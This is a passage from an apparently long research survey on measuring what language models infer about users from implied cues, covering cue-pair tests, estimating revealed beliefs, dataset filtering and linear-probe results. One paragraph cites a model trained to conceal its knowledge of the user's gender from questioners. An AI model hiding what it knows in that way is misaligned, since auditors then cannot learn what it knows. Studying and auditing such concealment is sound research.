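The decoder gets the pair right in all three cases. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because their writer chose each cue for the attribute people associate with it, so a decoder that perfectly reproduces these associations would get every pair right. Reading the activations only at the final question, which is identical in both versions, isn't enough either, because those activations can still carry information about the earlier words.

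Finding no difference is also ambiguous, because the subject model may have inferred nothing or the decoder may have missed what it inferred. The versions that state the attribute help to tell these explanations apart, at least for decoders that fail completely. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check on their own method by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% for the 70B version, so their method could detect a strong effect.

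### How close do existing collections come?

Choi and colleagues used three collections of conversations, none of which consists of cue pairs. The largest is SynthSys, which they made mainly to train their verbalizer. It covers 80 attribute categories, including the usual demographics and exercise frequency, with 3 to 20 values each. They generated system prompts that state or suggest each value, and user questions whose answers depend on each category. In one item, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. This produced about 400,000 candidates for Llama 3.1 8B, of which they kept the 78,964 where the model's behaviour matched the intended value.

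SynthSys can be used to build pairs because its user questions belong to a category rather than to a single value. A researcher can put two different system prompts before the same question about calories, and the decoder would then read the activations from identical words, as in the wifi example. Anyone could build such pairs from the unfiltered prompts, which are public in Transluce's *SynthSysPre* (Transluce published Choi and colleagues' work).

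Two system prompts written separately for two values of a user attribute can differ in length and tone as well as in the value, although a researcher could fix this by editing one into the other. The more serious problem is that the information comes from a description of the user rather than the user's own message. A model that is told about its user doesn't have to notice a hint, and often doesn't have to infer anything.

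SelfDescribe comes closer to implied attributes, because the user provides the information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 first-person descriptions for each of gender, country, occupation and religion. There are 62 countries, 62 occupations and 63 religions, so each has only about 16 descriptions. Choi and colleagues then added the same request to every description, asking for a realistic but hypothetical Wikipedia infobox about the user.

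This request is the only part of the user's message that stays constant. The description that mentions kimchi jjigae has no matching French version, such as one in which the user can't start the day without a buttered baguette. A French description may be about a different subject, so a decoder could tell the two countries apart by topic. A matching version would be easy to write, since only the food has to change.

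The instructions to the writers cause a problem that better editing wouldn't solve. Choi and colleagues asked for stereotypical descriptions, so the intended label is nearly always the stereotype. They then dropped the descriptions where the subject model's behaviour didn't match this label. That removes the *conflict cases*, in which the stereotype attached to a cue differs from the model's revealed belief. These are the cases where echoing the stereotype would give the wrong answer.

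Choi and colleagues used PRISM's survey answers on gender, age, region, employment and marital status. PRISM's conversations contain no planted stereotypes, but they also have no second versions that differ only in a cue. Two PRISM users who differ in age will usually also differ in what they ask, how long they talk and how they write.

The cues in real conversations are often weak as well. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), whose datasets include PRISM, had the reasoning model Kimi K2.6 guess users' attributes from their conversations. The model outperformed a baseline of always guessing the most common group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. Its F1 score for gender was 58.6 out of 100, against 49.8 for the baseline. For age, it scored 50.5, slightly below the baseline's 52.8.

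A researcher could combine the two approaches by changing one cue in a real PRISM conversation. The conversation would sound natural, and the edit would still isolate the cue. However, the survey answers would describe only the person who wrote the original. Unedited conversations would also remain useful, because a researcher can build pairs only for cues that somebody has thought of. Arora and colleagues make a similar point about their grammar pairs, noting that for many interesting behaviours, researchers may lack the hypotheses needed to generate paired data.

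Some other collections have part of this structure, such as Yan and colleagues' three versions of each scenario and Neplenbroek and colleagues' templates. The role-played conversations behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard have less of it. Their writer was meant to reflect the attribute throughout, so, as Garg points out, the label is visible in the wording by design.

A brief search found no published benchmark that scores verbalizers on cue pairs for implied user attributes, though one may exist. The most likely place for one is AObench, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first comprehensive evaluation suite for activation oracles, a type of verbalizer that answers questions. None of its 11 tasks is about implied attributes of the user, but one has almost the right form. It gives the verbalizer activations from identical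 tokens that follow different earlier text, and checks whether the answers differ in a meaningful way. With the two wifi messages as the earlier text and "What should I try first?" as the shared tokens, this would be a cue pair.

Other evaluations of decoders have either the user attribute or the pairs, but not both:

- *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tests whether an automated auditor can tell which gender a model assumes its user to have. The assumption comes from fine-tuning, however, so no cue in the conversation has to imply it.
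- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares several verbalizers on a corpus of encyclopedia articles, news, scientific and emotional text, chat messages and control prompts, rather than on pairs about users.
- *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026), a self-published and unsigned evaluation, compares a decoder's output for faulty computer code with its output for clean twins of the code. The false-alarm rate on 24 clean twins was 0.005. For user attributes, the message without a cue could serve as the clean twin, and any "expert" readout from it would count as a false alarm.

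## What counts as the correct reading of a conversation?

To use a cue pair as a test, someone must decide what a decoder should output for each of its two conversations. The writer of the wifi pair intended one user to be read as an expert and the other as a novice, but the subject model might give both the same patient instructions for restarting a router. A decoder that outputs "expert" for the technician's version would then mislead a developer who wants to know how the model treats its users.

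Using the user's true attribute as the correct reading has a similar problem. If a novice copies "access point" from a manual and the model skips the basics because it takes them for an expert, a readout should show that mistaken belief. So the correct reading is the revealed belief, at least for anyone who wants to understand or predict the replies. A privacy auditor might reasonably choose differently, since activations that encode a user's religion could leak it even if the model never acts on it.

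The revealed belief is still only an estimate, and Choi and colleagues concede that a model's "true" internal representation of an attribute may not be a well-defined object. Describing a model as having a belief is useful only if one estimate predicts its replies to many different requests. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this kind of prediction on questions that don't concern the user, such as which patients to screen for kidney disease and which player in a party game is secretly the werewolf. They gave nine language models 16 requests about each case, asking for probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

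For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models scored much lower. The same test would work for user attributes. If an estimate from one set of requests fails to predict the model's replies to another set, there is no single belief for a decoder to match.

### From replies to a probability

Choi and colleagues estimate the revealed belief by giving the subject model a request whose answer depends on the attribute. They append the request to the conversation, sample several replies, and show each reply to a judge, which is another language model (GPT-4.1-mini). The judge has to say which value of the attribute the assistant assumed, choosing from a lettered list that includes "none of the above". Since the order of the options can affect the choice, they repeat the question with the options shuffled.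 The revealed belief in value $a$ after conversation $x$ is the average of the judge's probabilities:

$$b(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}q_j(a\mid y_n)$$

Here $y_n$ is the $n$-th of $N$ sampled replies, and $q_j(a\mid y_n)$ is the probability the judge assigns to $a$ when the options are in the $j$-th of $m$ orders. If there are several follow-up requests, the researcher can also average over them or take a majority vote.

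Take the user who can't start the day without kimchi jjigae and then asks where to renew a driver's license. Suppose the subject model writes two replies and the judge sees each with two orders of the options. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| What the judge reads | United States | South Korea | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 names an American motor vehicle office, first order | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
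| Reply 1, second order | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Reply 2 suggests "your local licensing office", first order | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Reply 2, second order | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Revealed belief (mean) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Default belief (same request, no kimchi) | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The revealed belief is the United States, so a decoder that outputs "South Korea" is wrong about the model. But the model's default is also the United States without the kimchi cue. Subtracting that default leaves a change of +0.04 for South Korea and −0.05 for the United States, so the cue had almost no effect.

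Choi and colleagues measure this default and use it as a threshold for filtering their data, but they don't subtract it. Zhong and colleagues do subtract a baseline in their experiments on named users. They subtract the average result for ordinary members of the public from the average for each identity, then compare the difference with how much ordinary users differ from one another. A similar comparison would help with revealed beliefs, because the estimates can be very noisy. Choi and colleagues sampled only two replies per example when they built SynthSys. If the judge is always certain, two replies can only produce a belief of 0, 0.5 or 1, so a change of 0.04 is meaningless.

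### Scoring a pair by its shift

For a cue pair, the natural thing to compare is how far the decoder's output and the revealed belief each move when the cue changes. The decoder's shift is the $\Delta$ defined earlier, its probability for "expert" on the technician's version minus its probability on the layman's version. The corresponding shift in revealed belief is

$$\Delta_b=b(\text{expert}\mid x_{\text{technician}})-b(\text{expert}\mid x_{\text{layman}})$$

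and the decoder's error on the pair is the gap $|\Delta-\Delta_b|$.

The reply to the wifi message's own question ("What should I try first?") is poor evidence of what the model believes about the user, since the model may write "access point" simply because the user did. A follow-up that doesn't concern the fault is better, such as "How do I find my router's IP address?", "What should I look for in a new laptop?" or "Write a two-sentence profile of me for a neighbourhood newsletter." The judge then decides whether each reply assumes an expert, a novice or neither.

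The decoder in the earlier invented example gave "expert" a probability of 0.80 for the technician and 0.35 for the layman, a shift of 0.45. If the revealed belief moves from 0.28 for the layman to 0.70 for the technician, it shifts by 0.42, and the gap between the two shifts is 0.03. If it moves from 0.30 to 0.40, it shifts by 0.10, and the gap is 0.35. The decoder is right about the pair according to the intended labels in both cases, but in the second it greatly exaggerates the cue's effect on the model.

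Comparing shifts can hide an error that affects both versions similarly. Suppose the revealed belief moves from 0.08 to 0.50. The gap between the shifts is again 0.03, although the decoder's probabilities are about 0.3 too high for both versions. This error doesn't matter much for testing whether the decoder tracks the effect of a cue, but it would matter for a dashboard that shows users a single estimate. Researchers should therefore also report how close the decoder's probability is to the revealed belief for each version.

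Yan and colleagues have already scored pairs against behaviour. They built 50 matched dialogues for each of nine demographic groups and ended every dialogue with a request for five films. GPT-4o labelled each film as associated with the group or not. The behavioural shift was the share of associated films after the dialogue with cues minus the share after the neutral one. For example, two associated films after the first and none after the second gives a shift of 0.4. They then checked whether pairs with larger differences in activations also had larger behavioural shifts. Across five models, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 for cues to Black users and from 0.48 to 0.80 for cues to children.

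The size of a difference in activations doesn't identify an attribute, so this result doesn't yet show whether a decoder names the right one. But the same calculation could use a decoder's shift instead of that size. We would still need the gap as well as the correlation, because a decoder whose shifts are always three times too large would correlate perfectly with the revealed belief. A correlation also requires some variation in behaviour. The cues to White users changed the film labels so little that Yan and colleagues couldn't compute this correlation for four of the five models. The gap is still defined for such pairs, which can show how often a decoder reports a change that didn't happen.

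### What can bias the estimate

The follow-up request can itself push the model towards an answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for a story about "me" in the third person, the main character was almost always female. Comparing the two versions in a pair cancels out this kind of bias if it adds the same amount to both probabilities, but not if it pushes both close to 1.

The formula that Smolin and Wilder use for yes-or-no decisions makes this easy to see. Applied to gender, it would be

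$$\operatorname{logit}(p_j)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $z$ is the model's degree of belief that the user is a woman, $p_j$ is the probability that its reply to request $j$ portrays one, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The number $\alpha_j$ is the request's own bias, and $\beta_j$ is its sensitivity to the belief. Suppose the story request has $\alpha_j=4$ and $\beta_j=1$. A belief of 0.3 then produces a woman in 96% of stories, and a belief of 0.7 produces one in 99%. A large difference in belief has shrunk to three percentage points, and ten stories per version would probably all be about women. Averaging this request with better ones would dilute the shift.

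Fitting such a formula would let researchers correct for biased requests or discard insensitive ones, but it would take many conversations. Smolin and Wilder also fix the scale of $z$ using the probability the model gives when asked, and a model that declines to guess a user's gender gives no such probability.

Finding unbiased requests was hard. For the real conversations in PRISM, Choi and colleagues found two that worked: a "hypothetical but realistic" Wikipedia infobox about the user and an obituary. These worked only for gender and only on the 8B version of Llama 3.1. For the 70B version, and for age, region, employment and marital status on either model, they scored decoders against the survey answers instead, that is, against the true attribute. They attribute the difficulty to the information in PRISM being subtler than the system prompts in SynthSys. A cue pair that depends on "access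 point" is probably closer to PRISM in subtlety, so finding a request that works for it will probably take some testing.

The judge can also introduce error by basing its answer on the cue rather than the reply. A judge that sees a message about kimchi and then a reply about "your local licensing office" could answer "South Korea" because of the kimchi. In SynthSys this risk is small, since the judge sees the user's question and the reply but not the system prompt that describes the user. In SelfDescribe the description is part of the user's message, so the same template would show the judge the cue. Showing the judge only the follow-up request and the reply would avoid this. To check a judge that has seen the whole conversation, a researcher could swap the replies within a pair, so that the technician's message appears with the reply to the layman. If the judge still answers "expert", it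 is basing its answer on the message rather than the reply.

A subject model may also hold no belief about the attribute, and the procedure has to allow for that. Choi and colleagues' "none of the above" option does, but it could mean either that the assistant assumed nothing or that it assumed a value missing from the list, so separate options would be clearer. Their multiple-choice question for the decoder lists only the attribute's values, so the decoder cannot indicate that the subject model assumed nothing.

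Holmov and colleagues don't offer the subject model the option either. They ask it multiple-choice questions about the user and rescale the probabilities of the offered letters to sum to 1. For education, the only choices were "school" and "university", and Llama 3.1 8B chose "university" for 94% of conversations. More than half of the conversations came from a collection of adversarial prompts, so it is unlikely that so many contained evidence of a degree. A model with no view can give the same flat probabilities as a model that considers both values equally likely, so looking for flat probabilities doesn't solve the problem.

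Finally, the model's belief may change while it is writing. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which reasoning came before. If beliefs about users behave similarly, two replies to the same message can follow from different beliefs that the model had not settled on when the message ended. A decoder that reads the activations at that point can at best match the average over many replies.

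### Other ways to measure the belief

Asking the model directly is the easiest alternative. Choi and colleagues found that this often worked well on Llama 3.1 8B, particularly for attributes other than gender. On PRISM conversations, the 8B model's answer about the user's gender agreed with the survey answer 56% of the time. With the 70B model, on a somewhat different set of conversations, agreement was 26% for an open question and 6% for a multiple-choice one. Guessing at random between "male" and "female" would be right about half the time, so the larger model presumably declined or chose other answers most of the time. These figures compare the answers with the truth rather than with the model's behaviour, but a method that so rarely yields a usable answer can't be a good measure of what the model believes.

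Direct questions can also fail because a model has been trained to conceal what it knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes a model trained to answer as if it knows the user's gender but never to reveal that it knows. An automated auditor has to infer the gender from signs such as gendered words in ordinary replies, which is close to what Choi and colleagues' judge does. The auditor must always guess "male" or "female". This is reasonable when the model has been trained to assume a gender, but it wouldn't be for a model that may have assumed nothing.

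When a model is willing to answer, a direct question may be enough. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It captured much less for weaker models, which also often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet. Most studies of the user model use small open models, so they seem to need several differently worded requests. Holmov and colleagues' results also support using several wordings. They varied only the wording and option order of their multiple-choice questions, yet on average just 72% to 78% of the versions agreed with the majority answer. They acknowledge that the beliefs they measure may depend on how they ask.

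For SelfDescribe, Choi and colleagues began the model's reply with a Wikipedia infobox up to "country =" and let the model continue. This avoids refusals and guarantees that the reply addresses the attribute. But it measures what the model guesses when it has to write a hypothetical biography, which may be more than it assumes when it gives directions or advice. A model that fills in "South Korea" after a mention of kimchi might still send the same user to an American motor vehicle office. The infobox result is much more convincing if a practical request gives the same answer.

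The remaining option is to measure *surprisal*, which doesn't require a reply. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word, $s(v)=-\log p(v)$. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that this is surprise in the information-theoretic sense, not a human feeling. Neplenbroek and colleagues inserted "I think the race of this user is", or the same phrase with another attribute, and compared the surprisal of each possible value. The value with the lowest surprisal is the one the model gives the highest probability. Their conversations full of stereotyped interests significantly changed the surprisals for many groups, while the answers to direct questions hardly changed.

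Surprisal is also more sensitive than indirect questions. In the conversations where Gemma's answers to indirect questions named the user's stated age group only about 38% of the time, that group had the lowest surprisal in about 90% of cases. But surprisal can also be wrong. When users stated their gender, that gender had the lowest surprisal for Gemma in only 69% of conversations by the end.

Some words are more common than others, so comparing "expert" with "novice" within one conversation can be misleading. Comparing the same word across the two versions in a pair avoids this problem. If "expert" has a probability of 0.08 after the technician's message and 0.02 after the layman's, its surprisal is $\log 4\approx1.39$ lower after the technician's.

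A more serious concern is that the inserted sentence brings up an attribute that might otherwise not have affected the model. Neplenbroek and colleagues also apply their probes at the end of this sentence. The last layers' activations at that point determine the probability of the next word, so a probe and surprisal should partly agree there even if neither predicts the model's ordinary replies. Replies to practical requests are the better standard for scoring a decoder, and surprisal is most useful for detecting shifts too small to appear in a few replies.

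### What filtering keeps and removes

Choi and colleagues filter each of their three collections, and the rules differ in ways that matter for testing decoders.

| Collection | Rule for keeping a conversation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | The top revealed belief is the intended label, and its probability exceeds the default by more than 0.01 | 20% of candidates for the 8B model, 26% for the 70B model |
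| SelfDescribe | The top revealed belief is the intended label | 67% for the 8B model, 65% for the 70B model |
| PRISM, gender, 8B model | The infobox and the obituary give the same top value, whether or not it matches the survey | Conversations with a consistent belief, right or wrong |
| PRISM, other attributes | No filter | Survey answers serve as labels |

For SynthSys, two stronger models then checked the surviving examples and caught some of the first judge's mistakes, which left 66,697 distinct examples for the 8B model. This is a sensible way to make training data, because a decoder can't learn to report a belief from activations if the label describes something the subject model never inferred. The filter also removes questions that were badly written or didn't depend on the attribute. The labels are still imperfect, and *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), which trains another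 decoder on SynthSys, describes the dataset as "noisily" labelled.

The threshold of 0.01 is a weak safeguard against defaults. Suppose a model assumes the United States with a probability of 0.60 when there is no cue and 0.62 after a mention of Thanksgiving. The example meets both conditions, although the cue raised the probability by only 0.02, which is too small a change to measure with two replies. The kimchi example fails because the United States is still the most probable country.

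For a test set, the more serious problem is that the filter discards useful cases. Suppose 100 messages use a technician's vocabulary, and the subject model treats the user as an expert in 50 of them, as a novice in 15, and makes no assumption in the other 35. Keeping only the messages where the belief matches the intended label, "expert", leaves the 50. This removes the 15 where the two conflict and the 35 that would show whether the decoder reports a belief when the subject model has none. The intended label and the revealed belief are identical in the remaining 50, so no score on them can show which one the decoder is following.

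The PRISM rule avoids this because it depends only on whether the model's replies agree with each other. In the example, it would keep 65 messages, including the conflict cases. The rule also let Choi and colleagues compare their decoder with the survey answer and the revealed belief separately, and the decoder matched the belief more often. However, if the infobox and obituary requests both lean towards men, the replies will agree on "male" even when the model has inferred nothing about the user. Running both requests without the conversation would reveal such a lean.

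Filtering by label is especially wasteful for pairs, because both versions must pass the filter. If each version had a 20% chance of passing, as in SynthSys, and the chances were independent, only 4% of pairs would remain. The real figure would be higher, because the two versions share a carrier, and a question that works for one tends to work for the other. It makes more sense to keep every pair for testing and record whether the belief revealed in each version matches the intended label, contradicts it or is absent. The decoder's errors can then be reported separately for each group.

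## What do linear probes find when the attribute is only implied?

A linear probe learns whatever separates the labelled conversations in its training data. If the users labelled "female" also talk more about clothing design, the probe can learn to detect clothing design instead of gender. The evidence a probe can provide about an implied attribute therefore depends largely on the conversations used to train it.

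### How researchers train a probe for age

To train a probe that recognises adolescents, Chen and colleagues append "I think the age of this user is" to each labelled conversation, run it through the subject model, and save the last token's activations at one layer.

Each conversation $i$ has a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the user is an adolescent and 0 otherwise. The probe assigns the conversation a probability $p_i$, using the sigmoid formula given earlier. Training searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the loss

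$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

An adolescent's conversation adds about 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives "adolescent" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives 0.1, so confident errors add the most. The last term penalizes large weights. This matters because the age probe has 5,120 weights but only about 3,200 training conversations, so many sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly, including some that rely on chance patterns in it.

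Chen and colleagues train one such probe for each of four age bands at every layer. The reading is the band whose probe gives the highest probability.

### Probes trained on role-played users

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat-13B write both sides of 13,900 chats. They told the models the user's attribute and asked for a conversation that reflects it. They trained the probes on 80% of the chats and tested them on the rest.

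They trained two kinds of probe. A *reading probe* uses the activations at the end of the appended sentence. A *control probe* uses the activations at the end of the user's last message, where the model is preparing an ordinary reply. They compared both with asking the chatbot to pick the user's attribute from a list. They also steered the model by adding the probes' weights to its activations while it wrote, to make it treat the user as, say, older. They counted steering as successful if GPT-4 could tell which of two replies came from which setting.

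| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy of reading probe | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of control probe | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy of asking the chatbot | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Steering success, reading probe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Steering success, control probe | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

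Asking the chatbot for the user's gender failed mainly because it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. The reading probes were slightly more accurate than the control probes, but the control probes steered better. Part of that advantage may come from token position, since steering changes activations at the end of the user's message, where only the control probes were trained.

These accuracies are weak evidence of how well probes read implied attributes, because the chats mix implied attributes with stated ones. The instructions for age allowed the writer to mention the user's age directly, and about a third of the education chats came from instructions suggesting that the user might mention a diploma or degree. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the chats where the attribute is only implied.

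The same two language models also wrote both the chats used to train the probes and those used to test them. When GPT-4 classified users from the age chats, it agreed with the labels 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the reading probe. The probe probably did better because it had learned how these two models portray an adolescent. Garg found that a classifier trained only on the wording does almost as well as the probes.

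Chen and colleagues find that accuracy generally rises with layer depth, but this doesn't convincingly support their suggestion that the probe is not simply picking up the raw text. The appended sentence ends in the same word in every conversation, so before the first layer the activations at that token contain no information about the user. Accuracy has to rise as later layers bring in information from earlier words, even if that information is only a record of which words occurred.

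A test on Reddit comments is more informative because real people wrote them. Chen and colleagues put five comments by each of 3,044 Reddit users into a prompt and applied the gender probes without retraining them. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for men and women, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the comments may have stated the writer's gender, but the probes clearly learned something that holds outside role-played chats.

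The gap between 0.85 and 0.70 suggests that the appended sentence matters, perhaps because it leads the model to infer an attribute it otherwise wouldn't. If so, a reading probe measures what the model can infer when prompted, which may be more than it uses in an ordinary reply.

### The dashboard with real users

Chen and colleagues also had 19 people use the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education matched what participants reported about themselves 78% of the time on average.

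This is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were so similar. All 19 had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A panel that always displayed "adult, female, college" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming the two older participants were under 65. The actual panel was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), averaged over all turns.

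One man in Chen and colleagues' study had given no explicit information about his gender, but the chatbot kept suggesting dresses and the panel indicated that he was a woman. Although the probe got his gender wrong, it correctly identified the belief revealed by the chatbot's suggestions. Chen and colleagues observed several such matches but didn't count how often the panel and the replies disagreed.

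Participants also used the controls to look for bias. One asked for a 10-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot shortened it to 8 days after he set his socioeconomic status towards "low".

### Training on statements and testing on cues

Role-played chats convey the user's attribute mostly through stereotypes, so a probe trained on them can learn the stereotypes directly. Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided this by training their probes only on introductions, such as "Hello, I'm a 16-year-old". They then applied the probes to conversations where the user only mentions stereotyped interests.

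They collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits associated with 12 groups, mostly from 141 social science articles. The list includes some preferences that the articles attribute to the group, as well as stereotypes about it. They built 14,000 templated conversations of four types:

| Introduction | Topics in the next six rounds | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| States nothing | Neutral, such as bread or watching movies | 250 |
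| States nothing | Stereotyped for one group | 3,000 |
| States the user's group | Neutral | 3,250 |
| States the user's group | Stereotyped for a different group | 7,500 |

Each probe could output any value of its attribute or "no information", a class it learned from plain greetings such as "Hi, how are you?" Neplenbroek and colleagues read the activations after an appended sentence, as Chen and colleagues did. The probes classified introductions perfectly from the middle layers onwards. The results below are averages of the readings from the last five layers.

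This is a stronger design because the probe's training data contain no foods or hobbies. If the probe outputs "Asian" after a user mentions miso soup, the subject model's activations must resemble those it produces when a user says "I am an Asian person". The link between the soup and the group therefore comes from the subject model rather than the probe's training labels.

The design still doesn't show that the subject model attributes the group to the user. A conversation about Asian food could bring the concept "Asian" into the activations without the model inferring anything about the user, just as a mention of the boss's Rolls-Royce could bring in the concept of wealth. A useful control would include a user who discusses the same foods because they are cooking for an Asian flatmate. If the probe still outputs "Asian" for that user, it is detecting the topic.

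### How strongly do stereotyped topics change the reading?

For most groups, stereotyped topics made the probe more likely to output that group, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models. The table shows the share of probe outputs that matched the group by the end of the conversation, first with neutral topics and then with stereotyped ones. The neutral figures are calculated from the differences that Neplenbroek and colleagues report.

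| Group | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4% → 98.8% | 0% → 24.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Black | 28.1% → 87.0% | 0% → 13.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89.0% | 0% → 53.8% | 0% → 5.4% |
| White | 7.9% → 26.3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Female | 35.6% → 92.6% | 0.1% → 20.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Male | 60.6% → 71.9% | 0.3% → 10.9% | 1.5% → 10.5% |
| Child | 100% → 99.8% | 90.4% → 94.8% | 0.9% → 35.5% |
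| Teenager | 0% → 41.8% | 0% → 20.3% | 0% → 0.6% |

The models almost never named the stereotyped group when users asked directly. In the detailed results, they did so at most 2.4% of the time, far below a probe reading of 98.8%.

Indirect questions, such as a request for a story about a festival from the user's culture, are a better check on the probe. On Llama, stereotyped topics raised the share of indirect answers that named the group by 34.3 percentage points for Hispanic users, 23.7 for Asian users, 8.6 for Black users and 0.4 for white users. The probe's readings put the four groups in the same order. Four groups are too few to establish a correlation, but one would expect this agreement if the probe were detecting something the model uses in its answers.

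After stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma output "Asian" in 98.8% of readings, but only 0.2% of Gemma's indirect answers named that group. Keyword scoring misses some relevant answers, such as a story about the Lunar New Year that never uses the word "Asian", but this can't explain the whole difference. When users *stated* that they were Asian and then discussed neutral topics, the same scoring found the group in about 58% of Gemma's indirect answers, and the probe's reading was about 99.8%.

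The probe gave nearly the same reading for stated and implied Asian users, although Gemma answered them very differently. Gemma may have inferred that the implied users were Asian without using this in its replies, or its activations may contain the concept "Asian" because of the topic. Either way, the reading is a poor estimate of the revealed belief because it doesn't predict the replies.

### What happens when the user has stated a different group?

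When a user introduced herself as a woman and then talked about stereotypically male interests, Neplenbroek and colleagues' probe on Llama output "male" in 38.6% of readings by the end of the conversation, compared with 0.4% when the topics were neutral. For men with stereotypically female interests, it output "female" in 28.6% of readings.

Llama's answers changed much less than the probe's readings did, which suggests that Llama was still using what the user had said. When women discussed stereotypically male interests instead of neutral topics, the share of Llama's indirect answers that named only women fell from 59.3% to 54.2%, and the share that named only men rose from 3.2% to 6.1%. A developer who relied on the probe would greatly overestimate how often Llama treats these women as men.

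The probe's readings of Gemma changed even more for race. When Black users discussed stereotypically Hispanic topics, the probe output "Hispanic" in 74.2% of readings and "Black" in 23.9%. But indirect answers that named only Hispanic people rose only from 0% to 1.8%. For gender, however, Gemma's answers moved in the same direction as the probe's readings, as an earlier section described.

The probes also made mistakes when there were no conflicting cues. Among users who stated that they were white and then discussed neutral topics, Llama's probe output "Asian" in about 25% of readings. Because the probe was wrong this often about a stated attribute, a moderate reading for an implied one, such as 24.6% for Asian users on Llama, deserves some caution.

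### Does "no information" mean that the model has no view?

A probe with a "no information" class should output it for neutral conversations, such as those about bread or watching movies. OLMo's probes did so, and Llama's mostly did. But Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the age probes for Gemma and Llama drifted to "child" as the conversations went on, and that Gemma's predictions for other attributes became more random. In neutral conversations, the "male" and "female" readings from Gemma's gender probe added up to 96%, leaving almost none for "no information".

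The reading "child" has some basis, since a user who says that bread is their favourite food and asks where to get some water does sound young. But Gemma's indirect answers in these neutral conversations named a child only about 0.2% of the time, and Llama's about 1.6%, so there is little sign that the idea affected either model's behaviour.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to equate "no information" with a bare greeting. Only 42 of the 1,282 published introduction templates for age contain no demographic information, and all 42 are greetings or short openings such as "Hey, can I ask you some questions?" After six rounds about food and hobbies, the activations no longer resemble those after a greeting, but the probe still has to output a class. Training the "no information" class on full conversations about neutral topics would probably help.

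Surprisal gives another reason to distrust Gemma's neutral readings. The probe output "male" 60.6% of the time and "female" 35.6%, but at the same position, a female term had the lowest surprisal in about 76% of conversations. Surprisal has its own biases, but if the model clearly defaulted to one gender, that should have shown up in both measures.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model. They multiplied the probe weights for one class by a constant and added the result to the activations at ten layers while the model answered. Steering towards the user's stated group worked well. For example, when non-binary users discussed stereotypically male interests, the share of Gemma's indirect answers that named only non-binary people rose from 26.7% to 72.6%.

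Steering towards "no information" generally failed to reduce the effect of implied cues on the answers. On Llama, it raised the share of indirect answers that named the stereotyped group from 34.3% to 42.0% for Hispanic topics and from 25.8% to 32.3% for Asian topics. Gemma was a partial exception, since mentions of the stereotyped gender fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. If the "no information" class represented the absence of any view of the user, steering towards it should have made these answers more neutral. The failure is consistent with the class mostly representing greetings.

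### Do probes trained on statements transfer to natural conversations?

Holmov and colleagues challenge the approach of training on statements. Their re-creation of it scored near 1 on stated attributes but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Random guessing would score about 0.34, so very little transferred.

This result may understate how well Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes work. Holmov and colleagues covered 13 attributes, including the user's mood and trust in AI, which people may reveal quite differently from race or gender. They also read the last token of the conversation at a single layer, apparently without appending a sentence about the attribute. In Chen and colleagues' Reddit test, the probe that used such a sentence transferred much better than the one that didn't.

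Holmov and colleagues instead train probes on the model's own guesses about users in natural conversations. These probes scored 0.70 to 0.72 on new natural conversations from the same collection and 0.58 to 0.72 on stated attributes. This is a large improvement on natural conversations, and the guesses are a better target because they are at least meant to capture what the model believes. But training on them brings back a problem that Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided, which is that a probe can learn to detect the topic instead. For example, a model may usually guess "female" for users who discuss clothing design, and a probe trained on those guesses can learn to detect clothing design. Holmov and colleagues compare their probes with ones trained on random numbers, which doesn't rule this out.

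### What have probes found in real users' conversations?

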